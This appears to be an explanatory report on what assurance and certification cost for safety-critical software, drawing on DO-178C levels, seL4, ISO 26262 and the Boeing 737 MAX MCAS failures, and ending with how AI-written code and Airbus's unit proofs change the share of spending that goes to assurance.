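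Trustworthy Systems prefers to compare seL4 with conventional high-security software. The group quotes a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the second-highest Common Criteria level. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, but the actual project cost roughly $3.1 million. Nobody has traced the rule to any data, and the comparison favours the group. It is also slightly unequal, because Common Criteria requires an outside laboratory to repeat some of the testing and look for vulnerabilities, as Ferreira and colleagues describe, while the $3.1 million paid for a proof without any such evaluation.

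### Do the domains agree?

Many of the percentages for regulated software are above one half, but they can mislead on their own, because the figure for ordinary software is nearly as high. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Herb Krasner that almost fifty cents of every dollar spent on a large system over 25 years goes to finding and fixing bugs. That figure comes close to the "half" of aviation folklore, even though no regulator has approved the software, because it includes decades of repairs.

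| Source | Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makower and colleagues, 2010 | 77% (510(k)), 79% (PMA) | All spending during FDA-linked stages | Cost from concept to clearance or approval | Any separate figure for software |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, 2022 | 63% | Clinical trials and FDA review | Cost from concept to approval | Most software testing, which is in the other 37% |
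| Solcept, undated | 0.4 to 2.5 hours a line (ASIL C and D) | All project hours | Lines of code | Any split between development and assurance |
| Craigen and colleagues on Praxis, 1993 | 14% | Testing and delivery | Project effort | Unit tests and formal specification |
| Klein and colleagues, 2009 | 90% | Proof, including new tools | Building plus proof | Outside evaluation; tests counted as building |
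| Bernardi and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 50% | Finding and fixing bugs | Cost over 25 years | Assurance that finds no bugs |

The percentages should not be read as a range, because each one counts different costs. Averaging the 79% for a heart device with the 90% for a kernel would mix the cost of enrolling patients with the cost of proving theorems.

Total hours per line is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on which hours count as assurance. The Praxis tools took about half an hour a line, and Harpia's flight controls took 1.6 hours. Assuming Harpia's working month of 152 hours, seL4 took about 4.7 hours a line, and the team's forecast for a second kernel works out at 1.7. Solcept's range for the most critical car software includes both Harpia's figure and the forecast. This is only weak evidence that highly critical code typically takes about three times the effort of careful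 commercial work, because one of the figures is a forecast and another is a consultancy's range that draws partly on aviation. Part of the difference must also come from the programs themselves, because flight controls and kernels would be harder to write than design tools even without certification.

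## How fast does cost rise with criticality?

Published estimates of how much a higher criticality level adds to cost vary widely. By one consultant's figures, software costs about 50% more at level B of DO-178C than at level D, but by a set of industry averages it costs more than three times as much. Neither estimate comes from building the same program at both levels. The extra work each level requires is much better documented than the cost of that work.

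### What each DO-178C level adds

Level E software has no objectives to meet, although Umer points out that developers must still justify putting it there. The other levels build on one another, as Rapita Systems summarises:

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Also abnormal inputs, links between components, and every statement in the code |
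| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Also every outcome of every decision |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Also the separate effect of every condition, and the match between source code and compiled code |

Level C adds 36 objectives to level D, about half of the level A total. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires independence for 12 more objectives than level B does, meaning that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. The highest levels therefore differ mainly in who does the checking and how thorough it is.

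The coverage rules in the last column check the tests that engineers derive from the requirements. Suppose the fuel program starts a pump when the tank is low and the valve is open, or when the pilot has selected manual transfer. The whole expression is a decision with three conditions (tank, valve and manual).

Statement coverage, the level C rule, needs only one test here, in which the pump starts. Decision coverage, the level B rule, needs a second test in which it does not. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

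| Test | Tank low | Valve open | Manual selected | Pump starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the tank, tests 1 and 3 only in the valve, and tests 3 and 4 only in the manual setting. Three tests would not be enough, because they form only three pairs and each pair would have to isolate a different condition. If one test differs from the second only in the tank and from the third only in the valve, the second and third differ in both, so that pair cannot isolate the manual setting. In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

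The extra tests catch mistakes such as typing "or" instead of "and" between the tank and valve conditions. With that error, the pump still starts correctly in test 1 and stays off when all three conditions are false, so those two tests miss it despite achieving full decision coverage. Test 2 exposes the error because the pump starts even though the tank isn't low.

For a decision with a single condition, the same two tests satisfy both rules, so Level A adds little testing to a program made of simple decisions. It adds much more when a program has many compound decisions. Dantas and colleagues note that a supplement to the standard lets developers partly replace this kind of testing with mathematical proof.

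### Two sets of estimates for aviation

The most widely quoted cost increases come from Vance Hilderman, whose firm AFuzion sells training and consulting on DO-178C. His baseline in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* is medium-quality consumer or financial software, written by a company at level 2 or 3 of the CMMI maturity scale. He puts the cost of level D 15% above that baseline and level C 35% above level D. Solcept records a further 10% for level B in its notes on the paper. Together, these increases put level B 71% above the baseline, and Hilderman calls the difference between B and A "quite minor".

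The reasoning behind these numbers is specific enough to check. Level D is cheap because it requires little beyond normal good practice. Level C costs more because developers have to test low-level requirements, which describe the software in nearly enough detail to code from. Those tests exercise 80% to 90% or more of the branches, so decision coverage at level B needs few new tests. Level A calls for a hundred times more reliability than level B, but Hilderman argues that the extra reliability has to come from redundant hardware, which raises the cost of the product and not of the software.

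The data are weaker than the reasoning. They come from dozens of "gap analyses", two- to four-week reviews in which AFuzion, the consultant, compares a client's existing process with the standard. These reviews estimate how much work is missing but don't record what it eventually cost. AFuzion also has a commercial interest in making compliance look affordable.

The figures are also not fully consistent. Hilderman puts the overall increase from DO-178C at 25% to 40%, yet his increments reach 55% by level C. Solcept cites a separate Hilderman calculation that gives 40% for the step up to level D, though from a different baseline. The figure for the older DO-178B is ambiguous too. The white paper gives a 20% to 40% rise in "costs", but Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, applies the same range to "software certification costs", which would be a much smaller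 sum.

The main rival estimates come from the 2009 Rockwell Collins report on aircraft radios, which is also the source of the 3 to 12 lines a day for level A. The report contains at least two models. One, according to Solcept's notes, has increases of 54% from level D to C and 43% from C to B. Another uses the "industry experience" rates that Koopman copied into *Cost of highly safety critical software*: 25 to 64 lines a day at level D, 15 to 40 at C, 8 to 20 at B and 3 to 12 at A. The last column below converts those rates into extra effort per line, comparing fast teams with fast teams and slow teams with slow ones.

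| Step | Objectives added | Hilderman | Rockwell Collins increments | Rockwell Collins lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 36 | 35% | 54% | 60% to 67% |
| C to B | 7 | 10% | 43% | 88% to 100% |
| B to A | 2 | "quite minor" | no figure | 67% to 167% |
| D to B in all | 43 | 49% | 120% | 213% to 220% |

The Rockwell Collins report is also the source of the 150% overhead that Dmitriev and colleagues quote for level C, which means level C costs about 2.5 times the baseline. Solcept interprets the same report to mean that level D alone costs 2.0 to 2.9 times the baseline, so level C would cost 3.1 to 4.5 times the baseline.

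Where in a level's productivity range the baseline sits can affect a cost comparison as much as the choice of level. Dmitriev and colleagues built a small autopilot-disconnection system with heavily automated tools and a reduced set of objectives, and estimated their output at 30 lines a day. They report a saving of about 50% compared with 15 lines a day, the bottom of the level C range. Compared with the middle of that range, about 24 lines a day, the saving is roughly 20%.

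### What a general cost model implies

COCOMO II, the model Harpia used to plan its flight-control project, has a multiplier for required reliability. In the 2000 version, it runs from 0.82 for software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience, through 1.00 for ordinary software, to 1.26 for software whose failure could kill people. Barry Boehm and colleagues, who developed the model, set the values by combining expert judgement with data from 161 completed projects, which is a firmer basis than either aviation estimate has. But the projects were of many kinds, and the scale has only one grade for any risk to life. Levels A and B would both get 1.26, so the model cannot show a difference between them.

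Certification affects the multiplier for documentation as well as the one for reliability. Harpia's was 1.23 for documentation, and multiplying the two gives 1.55. By that reckoning, the same program with ordinary reliability and documentation would have taken about a third less effort. Harpia's output would have risen from five lines a day to about eight, still far below the 25 to 64 lines in the Rockwell Collins averages for level D.

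This suggests that much of the difference in lines per day has little to do with assurance. Flight-control software is difficult to write at any level, and software whose failure would only be a nuisance is often simpler. The comparison depends on the model's multipliers being about right, and they may understate what DO-178C requires. But they would have to be badly wrong for assurance to explain the whole difference between eight lines and 25.

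The 70% premium that Ganssle attributes to Benediktsson is probably a modelled figure too. In another column, Ganssle describes a calculation that gives the same figure for safety integrity level 3, using effort estimates from COCOMO rather than project records.

### Security evaluations and car components

The price of a Common Criteria evaluation is easier to see, because the vendor pays an outside laboratory. For its report *Information Assurance* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office collected sample costs from laboratories for evaluation assurance levels 2 to 4. The price depended on the laboratory as well as the level, since vendors could negotiate with any of ten laboratories. It also depended on the scope of the evaluation, and vendors tended to include features that government buyers didn't need. A simple comparison of prices by level therefore mixes the effect of the level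 with the effects of the laboratory and the product.

The audit's price data also don't cover the upper levels of the seven-level scale. According to GAO, the National Security Agency had to test any part of a product that went beyond level 4.

The laboratory's fee is only part of what a vendor spends. Vendors took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin, though GAO reports that later evaluations were faster and cost less if the vendor had kept those documents up to date. Vendors measured an evaluation's length from the decision to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories measured it from signing the contract to the end of testing. Estimates of an evaluation's cost can differ in the same way.

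For cars, researchers have had to assume how cost rises, because a common design problem depends on it. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent components that would both have to fail to cause harm. Each level has a number, from 0 for QM to 4 for ASIL D, and the components' numbers must add up to the original. Two components can therefore meet an ASIL D requirement as D and QM, as C and A, or as B and B. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, found no agreed rule for how cost rises between levels, so they made up several sets of weights. Applied to the ASIL D example, the weights give these costs:

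| Assumed weights for QM, A, B, C, D | D and QM | C and A | B and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 40, 50 | 50 | 50 | **40** |
| 0, 20, 30, 45, 55 | **55** | 65 | 60 |
| 0, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 | **200** |

Azevedo and colleagues tried the first two sets on an electric car's braking system with 24 ways for components to fail, which allows about 60 million billion combinations of levels. The first set produced one cheapest design, and the second produced four, none of which matched it. For example, the first set's design splits the requirement never to lose the driver's signal between two pedal sensors at ASIL B each, while the second set's designs assign it to a single sensor at ASIL D.

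None of these weights is evidence of what the levels cost. Azevedo and colleagues say that the two sets they tested are not real-world figures. In both sets, the step from B to C is larger than the steps on either side, an idea they took from a LinkedIn forum for ISO 26262 engineers. A trade article that Solcept quotes also has a jump from B to C, with multipliers of 2 to 4 for ASIL B and 5 to 8 for ASIL C, but it presents them only as factors that "could be considered".

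*ASIL-Decomposition Based Resource Allocation Optimization for Automotive E/E Architectures* (2025) presents a method for choosing integrity levels and hardware partly by minimising development cost. The braking example shows how much the results of any such method can depend on the costs an engineer enters.

### Where is the largest step?

Hilderman says the largest cost increase comes between levels D and C, where tests of detailed requirements begin, and calls it a myth that it comes between B and A. The number of objectives at each level fits his view, and so do the Rockwell Collins increments, though they are limited evidence. The Rockwell Collins rates contradict it, because the step from D to C is the smallest of the three in lines of code per day, for both slow and fast teams.

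A change in the standard may explain part of the conflict. The Rockwell Collins figures describe DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced in 2011. Hilderman writes that developers could meet level C under DO-178B with low-level requirements that had little detail, so level B took much more testing. DO-178C requires that detail at level C. If Hilderman is right, the old averages overstate the current cost increase from level C to B and understate the increase from D to C.

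We can't work out the cost of level A from the change of edition. Hilderman's point about branches that tests already reach applies to decision coverage, not MC/DC. The remaining branches may also be the most expensive to test, such as those that handle hardware faults engineers can hardly trigger. And if Rushby is right that MC/DC leads developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code, level A costs more than we would expect from its two additional objectives.

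The largest increase in cost may come before any safety level applies. Solcept's planning factors are 1 for ordinary product development, 3 for "structured" development (with written requirements, design descriptions and reviews), 5 for levels D and C, and 7 for levels B and A. Level E, which has no objectives, is also at 3. On these factors, structured development alone triples the cost, while levels B and A cost only 40% more than levels D and C. Solcept derived the factors partly from Hilderman and Rockwell Collins, so they aren't independent evidence. But Koopman's figure of 16 lines a day for software that is not life-critical supports the same conclusion, because it falls inside the level B range.

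The largest cost increase probably comes when a team starts writing detailed requirements and testing against them, whether or not a standard requires it. Level C will therefore add fairly little cost for a company that already works this way, while a company that doesn't will attribute the whole cost of changing its habits to certification. The evidence on the step to the top level is poor, and the increase there could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than double.

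An experiment proposed in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) could narrow the uncertainty. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the additional work for B and A in turn. The aim is to compare defects found with effort spent, but the hours alone would show how much effort each level takes for identical code. They would not include the effort of writing the program differently from the start. According to the paper, historical data that could answer the question probably don't exist, and industry is unlikely to release them if they do.

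### Isolating the critical code

Developers can avoid much of the cost of the top level by keeping most of their code out of it. Solcept advises separating safety functions from everything else, so that a fault in the ordinary code cannot interfere with them and the extra effort doesn't spread across the whole product. If a fraction *f* of the code needs level A and the rest can sit at a lower level, then

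average cost per line = *f* × (cost at level A) + (1 − *f*) × (cost at the lower level).

The geometric means of the Rockwell Collins ranges are 6 lines a day at level A, about 24 at C and 40 at D. At these rates, writing a 100,000-line system entirely at level A takes about 16,700 person-days. If only 10,000 lines need level A and the rest can be at level D, the critical part takes 1,667 person-days and the rest 2,250, about 3,900 in all. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation with Hilderman's increments, taking "quite minor" to mean 5% and setting the cost of ordinary software at 100.

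| Version of the system | Person-days, Rockwell Collins rates | Saving | Relative cost, Hilderman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at level A | 16,700 | | 179 | |
| A tenth at A, the rest at C | 5,300 | 68% | 158 | 12% |
| A tenth at A, the rest at D | 3,900 | 77% | 121 | 32% |

The larger savings are probably too optimistic. If the nearly sevenfold gap in lines per day partly reflects harder programs at level A, moving difficult code to level D will speed up the work by less than that. The critical part will also cost more per line than it would in a large level A project. The barrier between the parts needs level A assurance too, because a fault in it could let ordinary code corrupt critical code. Solcept adds that safety processes, documents and protection against hardware errors make up a larger share of the cost of a small safety function. If these extra costs doubled the cost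 of the critical tenth, the total would be about 5,600 person-days at the Rockwell Collins rates, still only a third of the cost of doing everything at level A. On Hilderman's figures, the saving would shrink from 32% to 22%.

Separation also saves work when the software changes. Aviation authorities can certify a partition, an isolated section of the software on a shared computer, without reopening the approval of the other partitions. *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (Rayrole, 2017) proposes approving parts of a single application separately, so that a supplier could adapt it to one airline or aircraft without certifying all of it again. Similarly, GAO found that security evaluators may be able to examine less of a product when a few modules perform all of its security functions.

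Partitioning also makes averages misleading. At $800 per person-day, the system costs $133 a line if it is all at level A and $31 a line if only a tenth is. The critical tenth still costs $133 a line and takes 43% of the total effort. An aircraft's software can therefore have a low average cost even when spending is very heavy on the code whose failure could bring the aircraft down. Partitioning works only where engineers can isolate the dangerous part. They can't in a jet engine's controller, because the whole product is a safety function, and it is far from obvious that they could in an AI model.

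## Does the spending make software safer?

Certified aircraft software has an excellent safety record, and the money spent on assurance has probably contributed to it. Nobody has measured how much, or which required activities the industry could drop without harm. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a manufacturer can go through the whole procedure and still build a dangerous system if it misjudges at the outset how much harm a failure could do.

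### The accident record

As of Rushby's 2011 review, investigators had not blamed any crash in passenger service on a software error. Three years later, Dewi Daniels reported in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that the world fleet had grown to more than 22,000 certified jets and software failure had still not destroyed an airliner in passenger service. Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, and warning systems that depend on software have nearly eliminated these accidents.

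This record is good evidence that something in aviation works, but there is no comparison group, because no airline flies a fleet with uncertified software. Rushby gives several other possible reasons for the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later standards. Airliners are much alike and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so one general standard suits them all and there is time to update it. Few companies make aircraft systems, most have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. A company in another industry could match aviation's spending and get none of these advantages. Rushby feared that aviation was losing some of them by outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety work.

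Pilots deserve some of the credit too. When a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. The incident doesn't count as a software crash, but only because the crew coped. Daniels suspects that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose.

### Which activities do the work?

Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of level A software, on how the levels differ, or on the effect of any single DO-178B objective. The closest evidence he cites is Andy German's 2003 study of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German used static analysis, in which tools examine code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. Rates did vary by programming language, from consistently high in C to one anomaly per 250 lines in SPARK, the best language.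 These results don't support paying more for level A, but they don't rule out a safety benefit either, because an anomaly need not be dangerous.

Daniels worries mainly about cost-cutting. People who want cheaper certification argue that some objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right, but an industry that doesn't know why its standard works could drop the part that makes it work. Not knowing also makes the standard a weaker benchmark, since anyone who sets a budget to match its cost may be paying for work that doesn't make software safer.

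Daniels proposes verifying one program to several levels and counting the defects found at each, but this would not measure the accidents those defects would have caused. In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, Wiels (2014) proposes a more ambitious test, a mathematical proof that any software conforming to the standard is correct, though she doesn't claim that this is possible. Neither paper reports results.

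Wiels's thought experiment still helps separate two ways in which certification could fail. She treats a standard as an abstraction, a simpler question that stands in for one too hard to answer. For example, the signs of two numbers are enough to tell whether their product is negative. DO-178 likewise replaces the question "is this software correct?" with questions about its requirements, design, code and tests. An abstraction is sound if passing the simpler check guarantees the real property. Certification is not sound in this sense, because people have found bugs in certified software. But Wiels can't tell whether the developers carried out the required activities badly or the objectives themselves leave a gap. More thorough work would help if the activities were done badly, but no amount of spending on the listed objectives would close a gap in them.

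Incident reports suggest that the problem lies in the requirements, which Rushby blames for essentially all failures of flight software. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Verification therefore seems effective at checking that software meets its requirements. Rushby concludes that DO-178B removes coding defects, though "at great cost".

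### The limit of testing

Running the software and counting its failures is the obvious way to measure whether the spending makes it safer. This works for moderate reliability, but confirming the levels required in aviation would take too long to be practical.

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which is about 5% when λT = 3. After T hours with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. The table applies this bound to aviation authorities' target rates for failures of each severity.

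| Failure rate to demonstrate | Severity it applies to | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Even these times are optimistic. The tests have to resemble real use, and testing has to start again after any change to the program, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

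Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around the problem and found none. One idea was to extrapolate. Each bug that programmers remove lowers the failure rate, so a curve fitted to the first few bugs might predict when the program will be good enough. They tried this on data from six programs and estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another idea was to test faster than real time, but this helps only with systems that rarely receive an input. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could be tested in 16 months, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

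Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail. Proving that three particular versions are independent enough would take as much testing as proving the reliability of a single program.

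Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To believe after this test that it would run for a million hours, they would need to have believed it almost as strongly beforehand. That confidence could come from the record of the development method. But if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same reasoning puts the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.

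Butler and Finelli conclude that regulators must either accept much lower reliability targets or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can validate such extreme reliability in complex software until it has been used a great deal. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still stand by that conclusion but point out that they never set a fixed limit. Faster computers now make it possible to simulate far more testing, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

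### What the standards rely on instead

DO-178B sets no numerical target for software errors because its drafters looked at methods for estimating the probability of such errors and decided that none was trustworthy enough. The standard relies on good practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase this unkindly, saying that aviation requires a very low failure rate and, since nobody can prove that software achieves it, accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification".

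IEC 61508 does attach failure rates to its levels, but it has the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its top level, but also recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished in 2011 that users of the standard still disagreed about what following its practices proves. They blame the industry's failure to record its results. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

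It is also odd that checking for correctness should make failures rarer, since a program is either correct or not. Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Littlewood and others, is that assurance raises the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

chance of failure ≤ (chance that the program is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if it is imperfect).

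Nuclear regulators assume that the software is flawed, and they require enough random testing to show that the chance of it failing is below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that flawed software will fail, so the chance of failure equals the chance of a flaw. On that assumption, the accident record would mean that DO-178B leaves only about a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw.

Rushby doesn't believe that aircraft software fails only once in a billion hours. Several incidents involved faulty software that had flown for far less time than that, which suggests a rate of one failure in ten million hours or worse. Aircraft are also tested extensively as complete systems, and developers claim no credit for this under DO-178B, the software standard. If that testing cuts the failure rate by a factor of 1,000, the standard cuts it by a factor of only about 10,000. These are rough guesses,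 but a benchmark budget share based on DO-178B work alone would leave out much of what makes the software safe.

The other option is to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safeguards. Rushby favours a simple monitor that detects violations of the safety requirements and then shuts out the main program. If the main program fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the combined rate of dangerous failure is at most one in ten million hours. These two figures can be multiplied, unlike those for three versions of the same program, because the monitor's chance of being perfect doesn't depend on how the main program behaves. A monitor can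 also be small enough to check thoroughly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing underestimated the potential harm from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle, and if the pilots corrected the movement while the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

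Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the tail surface, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In a real aircraft, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Pilots tried the new version in the simulator, and the grade stayed the same.

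On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail motor. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that Boeing had not allowed for how multiple simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots.

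Under that grade, Boeing had to meet the safety requirements for a "major" hazard, whose target rate allows 100 times as many failures as "hazardous" and 10,000 times as many as "catastrophic". A "catastrophic" grade would also have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because the rules forbid any design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a commentator's blog post, argues that even "hazardous" would have required a two-channel design.

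Boeing had reasons to doubt the grade. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing wasn't required to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four employees who knew of the result while acting on the agency's behalf had done so. The cost of certification had also become a reason to make MCAS look less important than it was. Minutes from 2013 record a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

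An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, the 737 MAX's anti-stall system, and only "limited involvement" in overseeing it (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function (*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and they may have been right. The panel itself warned that complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

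The fixes addressed both the design and the hazard analysis behind it. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail among the safety issues it had to resolve. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) records that the board also had Boeing explain how the hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for its separate systems fitted together.

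Whether these count as software crashes depends on the definition. MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers had intended, so it was correct in DO-178C's sense but far from perfect in Rushby's. More verification of the same design would probably not have helped, because even level A testing would have confirmed that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its one sensor read too high. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing from the MAX programme to save money, but regression tests only check that changes haven't broken what already worked.

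## Are assurance costs changing now that AI writes code and proofs?

Nearly all the historical figures come from projects in which people wrote the code, the tests and the proofs. AI models now do much of this work, which changes the share of project costs that goes to assurance even when the software has to be as safe as before. The share rises when coding gets cheaper and falls when checking gets cheaper, though neither change affects how safe the software is.

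### What automation does to the share

Take a project that costs 50 units to build and 50 to assure.

| What changes | Building | Assurance | Total | Assurance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Building costs 80% less | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| Assurance costs 80% less | 50 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Both cost 80% less | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Building costs 80% less, assurance 50% less | 10 | 25 | 35 | 71% |

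The developer with the 83% share has done the same checking as the one with 50%. If a rule required half of every budget to go on assurance, this developer, whose coding became cheap, could drop 40 of its 50 units of checking and still comply. The developer whose checking became cheap would have to spend another 40 units on assurance, although it already had all the evidence it needed.

If the old share was *s*, building now costs a fraction *b* of what it did, and the same assurance costs a fraction *a*, then

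new share = *as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)).

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so knowing that AI has made coding cheap doesn't settle which way the share has moved.

The jump to 83% also depends on all the building work getting cheaper, but writing code is a small part of building certified software. Coding took about 22% of the effort, by the rough split from Harpia's headcounts. Making coding alone 80% cheaper would cut the total by 17% and raise verification's share from 26% to 32%. A bigger change would need AI to take over requirements and design as well.

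Some evidence suggests that building software has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that would have taken an engineering team weeks. The program was four times the size of Harpia's. But the example comes from a product launch, and a migration starts from a working program, which already defines most of what the new one should do.

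Cheaper checks may not reduce total spending on them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects people to verify much more software once proof is cheap. He also expects AI-written code to increase the need for verification, because he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If a proof costs a fifth as much and a team proves five times as much, the share of spending that goes to checks stays at 50%, while the assurance becomes far stronger.

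### Airbus's switch from tests to proofs

Aircraft makers were automating assurance long before language models could help. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes how Airbus replaced many of its unit tests with a method called unit proof. Engineers used to describe each function in informal pseudo-code, work out test inputs and expected results by hand, and have colleagues review them. In unit proof, which some teams have used since 2002, an engineer writes the requirement as a logical contract that states what must be true when the function finishes. A tool works back through the code to find what would have to hold for the contract to be met, and then tries to prove that it does.

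*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) describes a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. Its contract requires it to read the hardware's status register exactly once and return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if the transfer has stopped and the error bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. The tool proved automatically that the function meets this contract for every possible state of the register, whereas a unit test would have tried only a few. For code with loops, an engineer usually has to supply an invariant that holds on every pass.

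Airbus had a strong reason to try this. Brahmi and colleagues, who worked on the process there, put verification at about 70% of development cost and rising. Because this figure comes from the manufacturer, it supports "half or more" better than most figures do, though no accounts are given to back it up. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) cite a NASA document for the claim that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. That would make verification 88% of the total, presumably in an extreme case.

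The savings are much less well documented than the method. Airbus set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but had missed that target by 2018. Brahmi and colleagues were very confident of reaching a 50% cut on two medium-sized projects, but had "no definite productivity measures". Their evidence was mainly about volume. In the data-transfer component, people produced 22% of the design, code and verification data, and tools generated the rest. This is weak evidence about hours saved, since the 22% may have required most of the thinking.

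The next year's results show wide use but still don't include costs. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2019), by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, reports that Airbus had proved 98.5% of the 3,315 C functions in three new products. Engineers wrote loop invariants for 336 functions and finished some of the proofs by hand for 75. Airbus made the process mandatory for new in-house avionics. About 60 developers had used it, each after 12 days of training, for a total of 720 training days, or roughly 38 person-months by Harpia's measure.

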